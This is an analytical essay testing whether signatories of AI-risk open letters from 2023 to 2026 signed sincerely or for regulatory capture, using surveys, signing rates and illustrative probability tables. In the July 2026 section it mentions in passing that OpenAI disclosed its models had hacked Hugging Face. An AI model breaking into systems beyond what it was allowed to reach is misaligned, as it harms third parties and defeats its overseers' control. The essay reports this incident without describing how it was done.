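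Andreessen is probably too suspicious of most professors, who earn the same whether they sign or not. His point applies better to researchers whose grants depend on concern about AI risk. One way to check would be to remove those researchers from the list and count the academics who remain.

Alexander relies on similar evidence when he argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. A survey is better evidence here than an open letter because it also counts people who are not worried. But Alexander gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey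 shows that concern is common outside the companies, but not that it is as common as it is inside them.

The same list of academics is much weaker evidence against the coalition version, which also predicts that sincere academics will sign. If the list had a 50% chance of appearing under that version, the ratio would be only 1.2, and a reader who began at 50% would move to 55%. Alexander calls the capture story "clearly false", but the evidence about academics counts mainly against the versions in which the signatories themselves profit.

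A high signing rate (the proportion of eligible employees who signed) at a company known for caution is also weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The employee version predicts a high rate because the staff own shares. Sincere belief predicts one because people who fear AI look for employers they consider careful, and those employers look for applicants who share their concerns. If a high rate had a 60% chance under the employee version and a 70% chance under sincere belief, seeing one would raise a reader's confidence in sincere belief from 50% to 54%.

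| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Rival to sincere belief | Chance under the rival | Chance under sincere belief | Ratio | Reader moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly academics without a stake | Signatories want profit | 15% | 60% | 4.0 | 80% |
| Mostly academics without a stake | Coalition version | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 55% |
| High signing rate at a cautious company | Employee version | 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 54% |

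The employee version predicts that the employees with the most shares were the most likely to sign. Knowing whether they were might help, but the result would be hard to interpret, because the earliest employees tend to own the most shares and may also have joined out of the strongest conviction. People who change employers are more useful to study, since a move changes what they own more quickly than what they believe.

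Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If the same 300 professors sign two letters, the second letter adds almost no evidence. The 80% is the probability that the people on this list signed sincerely, not the probability that AI is dangerous, and we can infer little from it about why any particular chief executive signed.

### Whether self-interested staff would sign at all

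A company's aims can differ from those of its employees, many of whom may fear the race for customers that the company has joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a common error, the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members, or the reverse. Critics make this error if they argue that Anthropic's engineers signed for profit because Anthropic would profit from a rule, as do defenders if they cite sincere engineers as proof that the company is sincere.

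Even if a rule would benefit every employee, an individual employee might not gain by signing a letter for it. Everyone's shares would rise whether or not they had signed, so a selfish employee could leave the work to colleagues. This is the free-rider problem, from which Mancur Olson concluded that self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or gives them a separate incentive. Elinor Ostrom notes that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

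Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and a rule would raise their value by 5%, or $100,000. If adding her name to a list of a thousand signatories raised the rule's chance of adoption by one in 100,000, her expected gain from signing would be $1. That is too little to make up for the time spent reading the letter and the risk of an argument with a future employer.

By contrast, if the rule would add $500 million to the value of a chief executive's shares and his warning raised its chance of passing by one percentage point, the warning would be worth $5 million to him. Olson also made an exception for small groups, and there are only a few leading AI companies. The free-rider problem is therefore a serious objection to the employee version but hardly affects the motive version.

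The employee version can be defended in several ways. Signing takes so little effort that even $1 might be enough to motivate it, and social scientists often explain voting in a similar way. Some employees may also overestimate how much their own signature matters. The most plausible defense is that signing brings a separate reward. Unions used to attract members with cheap group insurance, and an AI company's staff might sign to please their managers or fit in with their colleagues.

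But the employee version would then predict that signatures depend on what managers and colleagues want, and that the share price hardly matters. Staff would sign letters their employer liked, avoid letters it disliked, and have no reason to sign anonymously.

Sincere employees also have little to gain by signing, since one more name barely reduces the danger from AI. But people often support causes from which they gain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, whose hundreds of members probably had no personal stake in the death penalty. Someone who signs to say what she thinks achieves that by signing, whether or not a law follows.

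So the free-rider problem makes staff signatures less likely under the employee version than they first appear. A reader who cut the 60% in the last row of the table to 30% for this reason would raise the ratio to 2.3 and end up at 70% instead of 54%. She would have little reason to cut it if she thought managers were encouraging people to sign.

### Mixed motives and cheap signatures

The predictions assume that everyone has a single reason for signing, but an executive may fear AI and also expect to profit from its regulation. When both motives favour signing, his signature cannot show whether he would still sign if he had only one of them. His response to a rule that would make AI safer but cost his company money is much better evidence.

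People also sign letters they only partly agree with. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

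Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most had signed to get the attention of AI developers, regulators or the public. One of them, Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

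These answers cannot rule out self-interest, because only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and anyone who had signed for profit would be unlikely to admit it. They do show that people can sign a letter sincerely without endorsing its text, so the number of signatures is a poor estimate of how many people expect a catastrophe.

Signatures would be better evidence of concern if signing meant a sacrifice for anyone who did not believe the warning. A tenured professor gives up only a few minutes by signing, so a request from a friend or the wish to appear beside famous names may be reason enough. A start-up founder whose investors oppose the rule risks more, as does an engineer whose employer gives its models away. A few signatures like theirs can be stronger evidence of real concern than a long list from people who risked nothing.

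### What would count against the coalition version

Almost any list of signatories fits the coalition version. It allows for sincere academics, employees and people who have left the industry, and the people who profit need not sign. If a critic can always find someone who would gain from a letter, the list of signatories can't prove the critic wrong.

Scholars have long had trouble establishing when capture has occurred. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that no index ranks American agencies by how captured they are, and that people looking for capture see different things. Stigler thought that the true purpose of a law should be deduced from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

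Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote Noll's warning and propose a stricter standard. Anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in a way that could prove mistaken, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss compare weaker evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which justifies investigating the son but not convicting him. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, adds that a policy may match an industry's wishes simply because the public wants the same thing.

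The requirement that the industry did something is especially important for the coalition version. Critics who mean only that somebody would gain if the advocates succeeded are restating the effect version. To claim more, they have to say that people who would profit paid for the advocates' campaign, publicised it or otherwise helped it, and that it would have been weaker without them.

Jeremy Horpedahl showed that this claim is testable, using a case with actual Baptists and liquor sellers. For *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, he used the financial reports that campaign groups had to file when counties in Arkansas considered legalising alcohol sales. Churches often opposed legalisation, and so did liquor stores in neighbouring counties where alcohol was already legal.

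Horpedahl describes Sharp County in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*. In 2008 a committee funded mainly by churches raised just over $18,000 to oppose legalising alcohol sales in the county. Another committee raised about $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from distributors across the border in Missouri. Both committees spent nearly all of their money on lawyers, who got enough petition signatures thrown out to keep the question off the ballot. A member of the church group insisted that it had taken no money from the alcohol trade, and Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt him. In 2012 the liquor sellers formed no committee, and the churches lost after raising about $11,000 and spending most of it on advertising.

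The financial reports showed whether the liquor sellers were helping. A list of the Baptists involved would not have, because the churches campaigned both times. Between 2006 and 2020, 11 counties in Arkansas legalised alcohol sales, and in 10 of them liquor sellers had spent little or nothing to prevent it. This does not prove that their money decided the other contests, because they may have stayed out of the ones they expected to lose. Horpedahl cannot explain why they did not return to Sharp County. But the records showed when the sellers stayed out, so they could have contradicted the theory.

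In AI, the coalition version would be hard to defend if the advocates' main donors had no financial stake in the leading companies, or if those companies spent money to defeat the measures the advocates wanted. It would also be weaker if campaigns without such donors did just as well. Donations from a leading company's shareholders would support it only to some extent, since shareholders can also be sincere. Critics would also need to show that the money supported measures that would raise the value of the shares.

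## Statements signed mainly by people outside the companies

Four public statements about the risks of AI, published between March 2023 and July 2026, were signed mostly by people outside the frontier companies. Academics signed all four. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only the two that called for much less.

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

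The letter also called for permanent rules, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. Compulsory audits could favour large firms, so on the motive version of the capture explanation, their leaders should have liked that part. Sacks later accused Amodei and Altman of trying to escape liability.

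Anyone could add a name online, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names before the launch and said it had since improved its checks, which may explain the gap. According to the same page, the signatories include more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors.

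The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer on the early list, but nobody from OpenAI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

Some of the business leaders who signed had something to gain. An article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) pointed out that Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, whose image generator competed with OpenAI's. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while its competitors tried to catch up. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and it was probably too short for Stability AI as well. Still, anyone who signed the letter to hold back a rival was more likely to be from a trailing company than a leading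 one, which is the reverse of what critics usually allege. In the same article, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical" because Tesla had fought so hard against accountability for its self-driving cars.

The cases of Musk and Mostaque reveal little about the professors who signed. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews are more useful, though the sample was far from random. They wrote to the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, their own university. They asked for a half-hour interview and offered two questionnaires to people who were too busy for one. The 37 who responded lived on five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

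Many of the respondents' concerns were about the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought power was concentrating in a very few firms that would soon be more powerful than the largest nation states. Alan Winfield resented "mega companies" making fortunes from science that the public had paid for. None of the respondents would have left AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, and feared rules so burdensome that no one would sell an AI model.

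People who talk like this are unlikely to have signed to enrich OpenAI. The coalition version can accommodate them, since a company could use a letter whose signatories dislike it, but its proponents would then have to explain how OpenAI hoped to profit from a call to stop its next training run. The interviews are limited evidence of sincerity because the paper was not peer reviewed, the interviewees approved the way it presented them, and a few had worked for the industry. Phillip Isola had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, and Yu-Ting Kuo had spent 25 years at Microsoft.

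Academics were also divided over the letter. Within ten days, four AI experts whose work it cited had raised concerns, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The article also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no rule or deadline. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the day it came out. The organisers confirmed each one by email or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so false names were less of a problem than they had been in March.

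This time Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. Newspapers led with their names, and the statement came to be seen as the industry's own. In response, Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, charted the signatories' affiliations and found that most were academics.

The top of the list helps explain the reputation. Of the first 50 people on the center's page, 20 are at companies that develop AI: five each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two each at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the heads of Inflection AI and Stability AI. Another 22 are at universities and research institutes, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. The remaining eight include a congressman, a former United Nations official and Bill Gates. The page evidently lists prominent people first, so anyone who stopped reading there would conclude that people at AI companies made up 40% of the signatories.

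Belfield's count is evidence against the employee version and, to a lesser extent, the motive version, because neither explains why a professor in Montreal or Beijing would sign. It can't show why Altman signed, since an executive's signature is consistent with every explanation and he gave up nothing by signing this one.

Mostaque's signature is a little more informative. His company, Stability AI, had released open-weight models, which strict safety rules would probably hurt, yet he signed both the pause letter and this statement. A self-interested founder in his position would be expected to refuse. But he was only one founder, and he risked little by signing a sentence that proposes no rule.

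### The Mozilla letter

Makers and supporters of open models also signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published it on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The signatories accepted that bad actors can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that governments in a hurry could adopt the wrong rules and concentrate power in a few companies, which is the form of the capture charge that concerns the effects of regulation.

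Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng signed it, as did Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. Academics and campaigners with no such interest also signed. Like the May list, this one has a few executives whose companies stood to gain and many other people who would not gain. Dismissing the May statement because Altman signed it would, by the same reasoning, mean dismissing this one because of LeCun.

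The Mozilla letter's signatories wanted governments to pursue safety and openness together, which also weakens the assumption, often made by both sides, that anyone who takes safety seriously must want rules that favour closed models. Neither the May sentence nor the pause letter singles out open models, so neither would have been a good choice if the frontier companies had wanted a public statement that would hurt their open-weight rivals.

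### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the most demanding of the four requests. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

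thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatories soon after publication, and the institute's website has since shown 134,015. Anyone can sign this statement too. The organisers chose prominent supporters from very different backgrounds, whom Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists. They include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. The list contains no leader of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

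How much the companies would lose depends on how one reads the statement. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. thezvi took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and thought people could sign it without asking for a particular near-term policy. Even on these milder readings, companies whose stated goal is superintelligence would have to satisfy outside scientists and the public before building it.

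A determined critic could still argue that a ban on going further would benefit the incumbents, by protecting whoever was ahead when it began and sparing them the cost of the next training run. If company leaders had found this cartel argument persuasive, signing the statement would have been an easy way to promote such a ban. Their absence counts against the cartel form of the motive version, though not decisively, because investors value these companies largely for what they expect future models to do, and a chief executive who endorsed a ban on the most ambitious of those models would have had to justify it to them.

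The employee version also has trouble explaining why Bannon, Prince Harry and the evangelical leaders signed, since they have no obvious stake in the outcome. But few of the famous signers are AI experts. Their signatures are evidence that distrust of the companies had spread, but they add little to what the computer scientists had already said about the danger.

### The economists' letter

The most recent of the four statements is also the mildest. On 13 July 2026 a group of economists released a short statement warning of an economic transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. According to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people. They do not specify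 the guardrails, and the risk they name is large-scale job loss. They do not mention extinction.

More than 200 people signed, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Over half of the signatories were economists. The companies were well represented for a statement of this size. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reports that nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and investor Vinod Khosla. Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. One of the four organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

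Company staff made up roughly a tenth of the signatories and also helped write the text. That would matter a good deal if the statement asked for an identifiable rule. It doesn't, so a critic would have to guess which institutions the companies hoped it would lead to, and only a far more specific law could create a barrier to entry.

### When company leaders sign

| Statement | Request | Signatories | Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
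|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 for six months, then audits, certification and liability | 31,810, open to anyone | None |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Over 300 at launch, most of them academics | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and several colleagues |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until scientists and the public agree | 134,015, open to anyone | None among the prominent names |
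| Economists' letter, July 2026 | Research, and guardrails of an unspecified kind | Over 200, mostly economists | Clark and Dean |

Leaders of these companies signed the two statements that placed no burden on them and did not sign the two that would have stopped some of their work. Four cases are too few to test statistically, but the pattern is what one would expect if these leaders consider their companies' interests before signing.

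Their warnings may still be sincere. A chief executive may fear extinction and still think a six-month pause would fail, or that his own company should stay in front because it is more careful than the others. The Future of Life Institute itself supposed that the companies would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec, thought companies did not trust one another to stop.

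Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader who wanted favourable rules had a 95% chance of skipping both demanding statements, and a sincere leader had a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which would raise a reader's confidence in the motive version from 50% to 61%. This modest shift would be smaller if the reader thought a sincere leader's chance of skipping both was higher than 60%.

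The same pattern fits the advertising explanation at least as well. A company that wants to look powerful can sign a sentence about extinction, but it has strong reason to avoid a pause. The capture explanation requires a rule that would hurt the leaders' rivals, and neither of the statements they signed contains one. The pause letter did ask for audits and certification, but the leaders didn't sign it, presumably because it also asked for a pause. If the leaders were seeking protection from competitors, they did so outside these four documents, for instance in their lobbying.

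The pattern may have changed by 2026. In July, employees of frontier companies signed a letter to ask for the option of a slowdown, and that autumn Amodei called for speed limits on frontier development in his essays.

### What surveys add

The four lists overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Bengio and Russell signed the first three. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed the superintelligence statement and the economists' letter. Erik Brynjolfsson signed the extinction sentence three years before he helped organise the economists' letter.

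Alexander relies instead on the 2024 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to the group's *FAQ*. Respondents to the 2024 edition had presented papers at large AI conferences. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, giving an average probability of 18% and a median of 10%. A year earlier the average had been 16.2% and the median 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents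 change their minds.

About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results overstate concern in the field. In the most extreme case, which is implausible, everyone who ignored the survey would have put the risk below 10%, and the share at 10% or above would fall from over half of respondents to about 5% of those contacted. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gives an idea of how large the effect of self-selection can be. Before the speakers began, the median listener put the risk between 40% and 60%.

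Other critics object to what the survey asks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an earlier edition because it invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

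The bigger problem for Alexander's purpose is still the lack of a comparison between academics and company staff. Even separate results for academia and industry might mislead, because someone who works on AI for a bank or a car maker counts as industry but owns no shares in Anthropic.

University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named a threat to human existence, with similar proportions in universities and industry. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Another 4% mentioned aligning or controlling AI.

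The survey partly supports Alexander, because it found no sign that industry researchers are more alarmed than academics, which the employee version might predict. But 3% of the answers is only about 125 people. If, for illustration, a fifth of the sample worked in industry, about 25 of them would have given this answer. With so few people, a true rate of 2% or 5% among industry researchers could look like 3% by chance. The survey could have missed a fairly large difference between the two groups, and like ESPAI it did not single out the frontier companies.

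The two surveys are compatible, though people quote them on opposite sides. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fake videos before the next election. But the London result means that a statement about extinction alone leaves out what most AI researchers would mention first.

Alexander also points to the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe from outside the companies, while LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. If people warned about AI to make money, one would expect the opposite. Three people are a small sample, but they count against the assumption that those who warn about AI are always those who stand to profit from it.

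More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent poll on policy favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That position is closer to the pause letter's proposal than to anything the heads of the frontier companies had signed by July 2026.

### Whether the academics have a stake

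All of this assumes that professors have nothing to gain, and critics have several reasons for doubting it.

Some academics take money from AI companies, and others may hope to work for them. The second group has become a more serious worry. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describes friends and colleagues leaving prestigious universities for the companies, and Korinek organised a public statement while on leave from his professorship to work at Anthropic. But these ties are a reason to doubt a signature mainly when the company would have welcomed it. A computer scientist who hoped for a job at OpenAI might have been glad to appear on a list with Altman in May 2023, but signing the pause letter two months earlier would have been unlikely to impress him. The objection therefore weakens the extinction sentence and the economists' letter, as evidence of independent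 concern, much more than it weakens the pause letter and the superintelligence statement.

Another objection is that academics sign to deflect blame. A professor whose own research contributes to surveillance or biased software can sign a statement about extinction and feel responsible without changing anything. This applies the distraction explanation to universities, and van Erven made a similar complaint when he called talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. The objection is somewhat persuasive against the May 2023 statement, which names no present harm. It is less persuasive against the pause letter, which mentions propaganda and lost jobs before the loss of control over civilisation, and most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about jobs.

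The most direct benefit to the signatories is research money, which critics seldom mention. The pause letter asks for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", and the economists' letter calls on economists, among others, to do more research on AI. The professors who signed might expect to receive some of that money, and this probably influenced some of them. But this interest differs from the one in the capture charge, because a university grant does not keep start-ups out of the market.

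Most of these difficulties don't apply to the superintelligence statement. It contains no request for funding, and it opposes a goal that the most likely employers and corporate donors have publicly adopted. A professor who wanted funding or a job from OpenAI would have done better not to sign it.

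## The July 2026 letter signed by company employees

Nearly all the signatories of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and many of them probably own shares that a favourable rule could make more valuable. The letter is therefore a better test of the employee version of the capture explanation than the earlier statements, which are a poor test because few of the people who signed them worked for frontier companies.

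### What the signatories ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The letter says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier AI developers together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

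Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. They propose no licence, audit or limit on training, and do not mention open-weight models. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral guidance with government backing, so that a slowdown could be verified and every company held to the same rules.

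The letter is hard to judge as an attempt at capture because it proposes no specific rule. A critic has to guess what the tools would lead to, and the capture explanation predicts different signers depending on the guess. Self-interested staff at the leading companies would support a costly audit, staff at the trailing companies would support a delay at the frontier, and staff at all of them would support a slowdown that worked like a cartel.

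### Who signed on the first day

Late on 28 July, akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list and its comments into plain text as *Pacing the Frontier*. By then 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* gives a higher total of 1,293. The latest published figure is 1,324 on 2 August, from *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

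| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

The signature totals come from akrolsmir. The figures for anonymous signers, and the counts of job titles and comments below, come from a new count of the entries in the copy.

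Of the 18 others, six work at Thinking Machines and three at Inherent. Microsoft, Amazon, EleutherAI, Mistral, Imbue and humans& have one each. The remaining three appear to be Shengjia Zhao, Jasjeet Sekhon and Wojciech Zaremba, whose employers the list gives as "Meta AI", "Google DeepMind" and "OpenAI Foundation". A count that matched employer names exactly would have left them out of the totals for Meta, Google and OpenAI.

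Job titles are a rough guide to what the signatories do. About 41 have titles in safety or a closely related area, nine in sales, three in recruiting and three in operations. At least six run research for a whole company, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Zhao of Meta. At least 24 of Google's 124 named signatories have senior research titles.

These categories overlap, and the figures are best read as minimums because many signatories give no title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which Anthropic and OpenAI use for both junior and senior people. Nicholas Joseph has that title, and only his comment reveals that he leads pretraining, the first and largest stage of building Anthropic's models. The titles don't establish what proportion of the signatories were senior or worked on safety, but people outside the safety teams also signed, including six salespeople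 at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, who would have less to sell if a new model came late.

### Signing rates

That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with each company's headcount. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprinted his results.

| Employer | Signatures Trask found | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Signing rate |
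|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's staff counts are unreliable because people write their own profiles. Some people still list a company they have left or only did contract work for, and some employees have no profile.

The Google rate is the least reliable of the three. It uses a staff of 10,219, which must be DeepMind or a group of about that size, because Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people. But the signatures come from all over Google and include one from a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's true rate is therefore probably below 1.9%, and the rate for Google as a whole is far lower. Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have picked up a few mentions in the comments.

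The ranking of the three companies is probably still right. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would disappear only if LinkedIn's figures overstated the size of OpenAI's staff about three times as much as Anthropic's.

All three rates are low, partly because the letter had been public for only a few hours. But even if Anthropic's signatures grew in proportion to the total until 2 August, its rate would have been only about 11%. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, been busy, or never seen it.

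### Shares, managers and colleagues

The employee version predicts Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's staff own shares in a company that does little except AI, whereas Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a rule that protected frontier AI companies would benefit Anthropic's staff more than Google's.

Regulatory capture doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's staff signed at a third of the rate of Anthropic's, since both groups own shares in an AI company. Recruitment explains the gap more easily, because Anthropic has always presented itself as the more cautious company and so has attracted people who worry about AI.

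Another employee version is that people sign to please their managers or fit in with colleagues. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and their employees provided about three-quarters of the signatures. Google told reporters only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

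But if pressure to conform were strong, it should have been strongest at Anthropic. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed on the first day and the company publicly praised the letter, yet about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Pressure to conform also makes anonymous signatures hard to explain, since a manager cannot give credit to someone whose name is missing. At Anthropic, 128 people signed anonymously even though their own chief executive had signed the letter. They may have worried about strangers online or a future employer, or just valued their privacy.

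Anonymity is not evidence against the simpler claim that people signed to raise the value of their shares, because an anonymous signature adds as much to the number of signatures as a named one. The free-rider problem is a better objection to that claim.

The share of signatories who signed anonymously was about twice as high at Google as at OpenAI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests people were more careful when their employer had not backed the letter. Meta doesn't fit this pattern, but 62 signatories are too few for a firm conclusion.

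Writing a public comment to explain one's signature takes more effort than adding a name, and it can cause more trouble later. About 22% of Meta's signatories wrote one (14 people, including Zhao), compared with 8% at Google and 4 or 5% at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed the letter, therefore probably had a larger share of casual signatories, as one would expect if some of their staff were going along with colleagues. Another possible explanation is that the organisers asked for more comments from companies with few signatures.

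Those 70 comments are mostly about competition between companies, the speed of progress and the need for international agreement. None mentions open-weight models, start-ups or licences. That omission proves little, because anyone who had signed to hurt a competitor would be unlikely to say so.

Two comments address the critics' concern directly. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" and wary of how governments might use such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. He signed because he thought people should start designing a better mechanism before a crisis produced a bad one.

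The commenters also disagreed about what should happen next. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", and his colleague Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately. They had not agreed on a particular rule to lobby for.

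### Executives and endorsements

Anthropic's chief executive signed this letter but had not signed the 2023 pause letter or the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also signed. Altman and Hassabis are not among the prominent names on the first day's list, though DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg signed soon afterwards.

Amodei's signature fits the pattern of the earlier statements, which company leaders signed when the request required no sacrifice from them. The July 2026 letter also would not affect their current work, but it is less comfortable for them than the 2023 sentence about extinction because it asks governments to prepare for slowing down the work their companies do.

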